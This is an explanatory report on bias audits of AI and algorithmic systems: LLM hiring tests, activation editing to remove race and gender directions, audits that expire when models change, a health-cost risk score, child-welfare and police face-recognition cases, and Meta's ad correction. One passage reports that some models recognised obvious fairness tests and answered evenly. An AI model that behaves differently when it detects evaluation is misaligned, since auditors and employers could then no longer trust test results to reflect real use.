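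### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

In earlier paired tests, a sentence or two telling the model to ignore race and gender removed most of the measured bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with short prompts and then made the prompts more like an employer's. They added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

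The results are averages over four anti-bias instructions of different lengths. With the short prompts, four open models (models whose internal workings anyone can inspect and change) had gaps of 2 percentage points or less. When details about Meta were added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

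The racial gaps changed unpredictably with the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no immediately. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases praising diversity, taken from Meta's careers page, left gaps of similar size, so this language does not seem to explain the direction of the bias.

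Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the short prompts leave a preference in place that is too weak to change many decisions. Consistent with this, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that acceptance rates in its hiring task did not differ significantly between groups, but the internal signals that influenced those decisions did. A stricter standard or a different prompt could bring more candidates close enough to the borderline for this difference to affect decisions.

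### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change the model's internal state while it reads an application. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. The method, affine concept editing, works as follows:

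1. Run the model on synthetic texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and call the midpoint $b$.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation $v$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint.

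For one direction, the last step is

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. Karvonen and Marks subtract one such term for race and another for gender.

In a made-up example, the averages for two groups lie at 5 and 1 along $u$, so the midpoint is 3. An application with a name typical of the first group produces an activation at 4.5, and the same application with a name typical of the second group produces one at 1.2. The edit moves both to 3. It does not change anything at right angles to $u$, including any information about race or gender that the model stores there.

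They had first tried removing the component along $u$, which moves both activations to 0. The Gemma-3 models could then no longer give valid answers, probably because 0 can be far from any value the models normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the prompts included the company details and the demand for the top 10%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the synthetic texts came from a different dataset. An earlier attempt by other researchers on two smaller models removed only about half of the bias and generalized poorly to new prompts.

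Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8% in settings where the models had not been biased.

Karvonen and Marks did not test the edit in actual hiring. Their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and their candidates were only Black or White and only men or women. None of the 2026 tests described below used the edit. To use it, an employer needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't give customers. The evidence is better than Amsterdam's was before its pilot, because the edit worked on prompts and résumés unlike the texts used to build it, but it comes from simulated decisions. The next step would be to run the edit on an employer's own prompts and applicants and compare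 who gets interviews with and without it.

### Short bias tests and realistic writing

Developers have also published scores on short bias tests when releasing new models. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether such tests predict bias in longer pieces of writing. In one short test, models had to identify whom "he" referred to in sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Two others measured which gendered words a model predicted after the name of an occupation. For comparison, they had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, covering 40 occupations in all three.

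They scored the writing with three measures:

- Skew is how much more often the characters are male than female.
- Neutrality is the average distance from an even split within each occupation, in either direction.
- Stereotype is how much more often a character's gender matches the majority in that occupation.

How biased a model appears depends on the measure. If a model describes every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, and writes about the two jobs equally often, its skew is zero, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 1, the worst possible.

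Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. On three writing tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The results for four Google models were similar, and results also differed between the writing tasks.

Seven models from two families are too few to show that short tests never help, and these models are now old. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts themselves instead of sampling real requests. Still, a developer who wants to use a short test as evidence about realistic writing should first show that the test's scores are related to bias in that writing. Google and Anthropic published scores for PaLM 2 and early Claude models on BBQ, a set of short questions about people from different groups, and Anthropic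 noted an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. Lum and colleagues did not test BBQ, so that improvement may be real, but an employer or a parent asking for a bedtime story can't use it to predict what the model will write.

### Different models, different directions

Gao, Jiang and Yan found that only GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates. Of 13 models released since the start of 2024, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, though two of those gaps are not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable racial or gender gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan describe the change since GPT-3.5 as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only model they tested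 from before 2024.

Other tests found a preference for men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 real job adverts and asked medium-sized open models to choose whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models tended to choose men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gao, Jiang and Yan instead showed the model one candidate at a time.

Keita and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. They ran each model both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions of the résumés received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

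But the male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronoun, using 300 résumés and four of the models. Masculine wording, which a test that changed only names would have missed, raised the estimate in all eight cases. A male name, title and pronoun raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

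The same model can favour women for interviews but assign them lower pay. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models assigned women lower salaries than equally qualified men, and treats it as the clearest case of the same models producing contradictory results. An employer who uses a model for both decisions needs to test the model on each.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the largest null result for recent models. The study sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated Black candidates 0.05 points higher than White candidates on a five-point scale, a difference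 that was not significant.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a hiring penalty larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four candidates. The test could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 places for loans and 0.23 places for emergency patients.

They also found that the models recognised an obvious test. When four applications differed only in names signalling different races, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Equal rankings in such tests reveal little about how a model would treat candidates who really differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models called a fairness test only 2% of the time.

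The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places, which in standardised terms is about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An employer can reduce this effect of order by shuffling the candidates and averaging the results.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias. It tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, using names associated with race and ethnicity and Indian surnames associated with caste. This agreement makes it more likely that recent models treat candidates with different names about equally in simple screening tasks. It doesn't show whether they would do so under the conditions in which Karvonen and Marks found bias, because Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately kept their prompts minimal.

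An employer also can't assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models to imagine who had written childish sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to boys more often than masculine ones to girls. Mistral Small 4 did the opposite, and GPT-5.5 showed no significant difference. The task didn't involve hiring, so the result is evidence only that the models differ.

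### How a bias audit can expire

A provider can also change a model after an employer has tested it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) simulated a venture capital fund that used language models to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries.

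Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran each of the six models available in October 2026 on six different pitches. Each run covered 216 founder profiles with 25 requests per profile, for a total of 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

The most consistent bias favoured elite universities and appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. Founders with female names also received more money in all of those runs. In October, the preference for elite universities was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

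Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini measured its biases with identical prompts both times, in standard deviations of the amount invested. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage of a French name over a White American one fell from 0.30 to zero. If none of the nine biases measured had changed, overall differences this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 comparisons.

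The newer models that replaced the original four also favoured elite universities, but to different degrees.

| Models compared | Advantage, old model | Advantage, new model | In euros, old model | In euros, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
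| Mistral Large, 2024 and 2025 versions | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Whether the bias grew can depend on the unit used to measure it. For Mistral, the advantage more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, because the new model's investments varied much less.

DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

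The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than it appears from the headline result. No single bias changed significantly after Facchini accounted for differences between individual names and for multiple tests. There is also no record in the 2025 responses of which model produced them, so the comparison relies on identifying the model from the saved program that sent the requests.

Ordinary variation between runs is another possible explanation. GPT-4.1's elite advantage was almost the same five weeks after the second test (0.38), which counts against this explanation. But Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, and Facchini repeated the test only once for each model. Among the replacements, only the OpenAI pair had both models tested on the same day, and only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained statistically significant under the strictest correction.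 Facchini also developed the theory about expiring audits after seeing the data from the first two rounds.

An investor might also defend a preference for elite universities as a judgement about the founder's ability. Facchini claims only that the measurement went out of date, not that the preference is unfair. That argument holds even if GPT-4.1 never changed, because a year later providers had retired two of the other three models from 2025, and the service Facchini used had withdrawn the third.

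New York City's law lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found no notice period that long in providers' documents. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but the company gave three for GPT-4.1. Mistral also promised six months and gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, while the old name continued to work.

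Facchini recommends that employers use a fixed version of a model where one exists, record which model produced each response, and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a change. Those steps would detect a replacement like Google's. They could miss a change if the provider neither announces it nor renames the model, so an employer would also need to rerun a small set of paired tests regularly.

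## Audits and interviews: wrong targets, missing data and withdrawn fixes

Repeating a paired test can show that a language model has changed, but it can't show that a model is predicting the wrong thing, because it only compares the model's outputs with one another. To find a wrong target, someone has to link those outputs to separate records of what the institution wanted to know.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

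Many US health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that helps choose these patients. The hospital in the study automatically put forward for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

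The score used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average the next year and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

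Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates how much a new target could raise the share, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a model makes its predictions.

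Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different targets, and the change was smaller. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
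| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The retrained model found fewer expensive patients and more ill ones, which is appropriate for a programme for ill patients.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, but the test used past records, so it doesn't show how a revised score affected patients.

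Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected very little. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among people with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Why better training would repeat the mistake

Write $h(x)$ for the average need of patients with record $x$, measured as what their care would cost if everyone had equal access to it. Write $g(x)$ for the average cost that insurers actually record for them. The error of a model $f$ then splits into two parts:

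$$f(x) - h(x) = \big(f(x) - g(x)\big) + \big(g(x) - h(x)\big).$$

Noise injection, data augmentation and ensembles can shrink the first part. They can't shrink the second, because it comes from the labels.

Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care (the numbers are invented). One has always had good access to doctors, and patients with similar records cost $10,000 on average. The other has had less care, and patients with similar records cost $8,200 on average. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. If single models' predictions scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of $1,000, one model accepts the first patient 84% of the time and the second 21% of the time. Averaging 25 independent models reduces the standard deviation to $200, so the ensemble accepts the first patient almost every time and the second almost never.

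The ensemble is better at predicting cost, so it rejects the second patient more reliably. Data augmentation has the same problem, since every altered copy of a patient's record keeps the original cost as its label. Bishop's derivation shows that input noise still leads the model towards the average recorded answer. A developer who used cost to test for bias would see no serious gap to correct.

### Audits of systems that score the public

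Wrong targets also appear in one of the few detailed audits from outside the richest countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent evaluations of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, or roughly ten to fifteen by a strict definition. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

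Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, an auditing organisation that carried out several of these evaluations. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a child-welfare model for an unnamed Latin American government. The model uses records of 3.9 million children and recommends alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but it predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that this one was chosen because the model could predict it best.

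Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because places are limited, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The training data counts these children as safe, so the model directs caseworkers towards children who resemble the agency's past cases.

The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents from both training and testing. The model still scores these children every month, although none of its test results apply to them. Migrant children were probably underrepresented too, since many lack a national identification number. The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, perhaps only because it had less information about the foreign children.

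Leaving out a group label did not remove bias either. The developers had excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risks, and the exclusion made this difference harder to monitor. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. Employers who stopped pymetrics from collecting applicants' race also made group differences harder to monitor.

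The model had a reported AUC of 0.94, but at the cut-off for alerts it flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the children, not on how common separation is or where the cut-off lies, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right to say that the rarity of separation, about 3 in 1,000 children, inflated it. At that rate, 300 of every 100,000 children would be separated. An office that followed up the top 5% of scores would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300, so only about one flagged child in 23 would later be separated.

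A second Eticas audit shows why auditors need to look at attributes such as age and sex in combination. It examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when patients are deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women. The audit also found a high rate of missed cases among women of that age. A check by sex alone would have averaged these women with older ones.

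These cases show how systems fail, but not how often. Auditors can examine only the systems they can access. Amnesty International, for example, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but was refused access. Development funders arranged much of Eticas's access, and developers who volunteer for scrutiny may be more careful than most, which would make failures look too rare. Other investigations begin because somebody already suspects harm, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

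The child-welfare report is also still unpublished, so outsiders can't check its figures or find out whether the government fixed anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of auditors. That is a reason to be careful with their broader claims about what audits achieve, though it doesn't undermine specific findings such as the missing age group.

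### What interviews add

Interviews can help explain why a measured problem remains unsolved. Ojewale and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), interviewed audit experts and reviewed 435 tools. They divided an audit into seven stages, from discovering possible harms to advocacy, when auditors use their results to press for change. Kun points out that no stage clearly corresponds to updating the system. Auditors can therefore finish their work without the model being changed.

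Experience of real audits is also limited. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey of the field in which only 37% of self-identified practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. The leaders interviewed for that survey all came from US and British institutions. Interviews with such a group can reveal obstacles that test scores miss, but because they record what people say about their work, they can't establish whether a fairness tool reduces bias in use or how many teams measure a gap without trying to fix it.

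### A stricter police threshold, withdrawn after a month

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns photos whose similarity to the suspect's picture exceeds a threshold. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory.

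The laboratory measured how often the software returned a candidate when the right person wasn't in the database. In *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, Quinn reports rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the government published these results in December 2025. National Police Chiefs' Council documents, obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that the council learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, this significantly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

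These figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be the wrong person. The police could have measured the loss by running searches with known answers at both thresholds and counting how often each threshold returned the right person.

How much a higher threshold reduces bias also depends on whether bias is measured as the difference between error rates or as their ratio. Suppose the similarity scores of wrong matches follow bell curves with the same spread for Black and white people, and the threshold starts where the error rates are 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. Raising it by one standard deviation would cut the rates to about 0.5% and 0.0007%. The difference would shrink from more than five percentage points to less than half a point, but the ratio would rise from about 140 to about 700. For someone at risk of a false match,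 the smaller difference matters more. Still, a higher threshold would mainly make wrong matches rarer, and the software would not become equally good at telling people apart in both groups.

The Home Office summary doesn't mention the reversal. It says that trained staff check every possible match and that the software more often returns wrong results for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

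Human checks proved less dependable than the summary implied. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. It also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned because of a wrong match.

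The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in testing. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, also promises legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. The police withdrew the higher threshold because they judged its drawbacks too great, whereas Amsterdam's reweighting failed because the data changed.

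### Meta's correction for housing adverts

Meta couldn't withdraw its correction so easily, because a court was supervising it. In June 2022, the company settled a US government case alleging that its housing adverts reached people unequally by race, sex and other characteristics. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which measures who is seeing an advert while it runs and adjusts the bids for showing it to different users.

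"Variance" here means the distance between the advert's actual audience and its eligible audience:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|,$$

where $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the times the advert was shown, and $e_g$ is the group's share of all adverts recently shown to eligible users. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the showings, the variance is 10%.

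The settlement required a racial variance of 10% or less for at least 80.1% of housing adverts shown 300 times or more. Meta reached 83.8% between May and August 2024 and met all its other targets, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is the outside reviewer named under the settlement, but Meta pays it and supplied the aggregated data it used.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested Meta's correction by buying adverts. They ran each advert twice, once declared as housing, which switches the correction on, and once without that label. Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label, so they used adverts for other things, including golf and a hair product. The correction reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. Differences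 by sex were mostly small even without the correction.

This result is partly circular. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected adverts, and each advert's audience would tend to resemble that average anyway. But if the correction had done nothing, adverts for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women should still have reached different people. The test is therefore good evidence that the system evens out audiences, but weaker evidence that it evens them out to the right level.

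Adverts with the correction reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests of the hair advert, both groups being compared saw it less, so some of the improvement came from reducing access for everyone. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. This suggests that much of the lost reach and added cost comes from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

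The targets also count showings instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero if the eligible audience were evenly split. They give every advert equal weight, too. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could in principle meet a target of 81% of adverts while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that it does this.

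Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. In three repetitions with the hair advert, Black users received 43–44% of the showings when it was declared as a housing advert, 55–60% when declared as a job or credit advert, and 60–65% with no correction. This test used only one advert, but the correction was much weaker for the adverts where nobody could enforce it. When the Justice Department agreed the housing targets, it announced that court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026.

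Meta's correction probably kept working after deployment because the system keeps measuring the gap and responding to it, whereas Amsterdam and pymetrics fixed their models using data collected beforehand. Continuous correction is easier for adverts because Meta can see each showing immediately, while a welfare office has to wait for its investigations to finish.

### What the law requires

New York City has enforced its audit law for automated hiring tools since July 2023. It requires yearly audits but not continuous checks. The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and public benefits. Providers must monitor these systems once they are in use. Before using them, some deployers must assess the effects on people's rights and arrange ways to correct mistakes. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Ragnedda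 and Ruiu reported that month that a political agreement had postponed them.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after the institution has chosen what to predict can still certify a system with the wrong target. They want auditors to ask who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal. Those questions would have exposed the problem in the child-welfare model, whose target was chosen because the model could predict it well, not because it came closest to measuring violations of children's rights.
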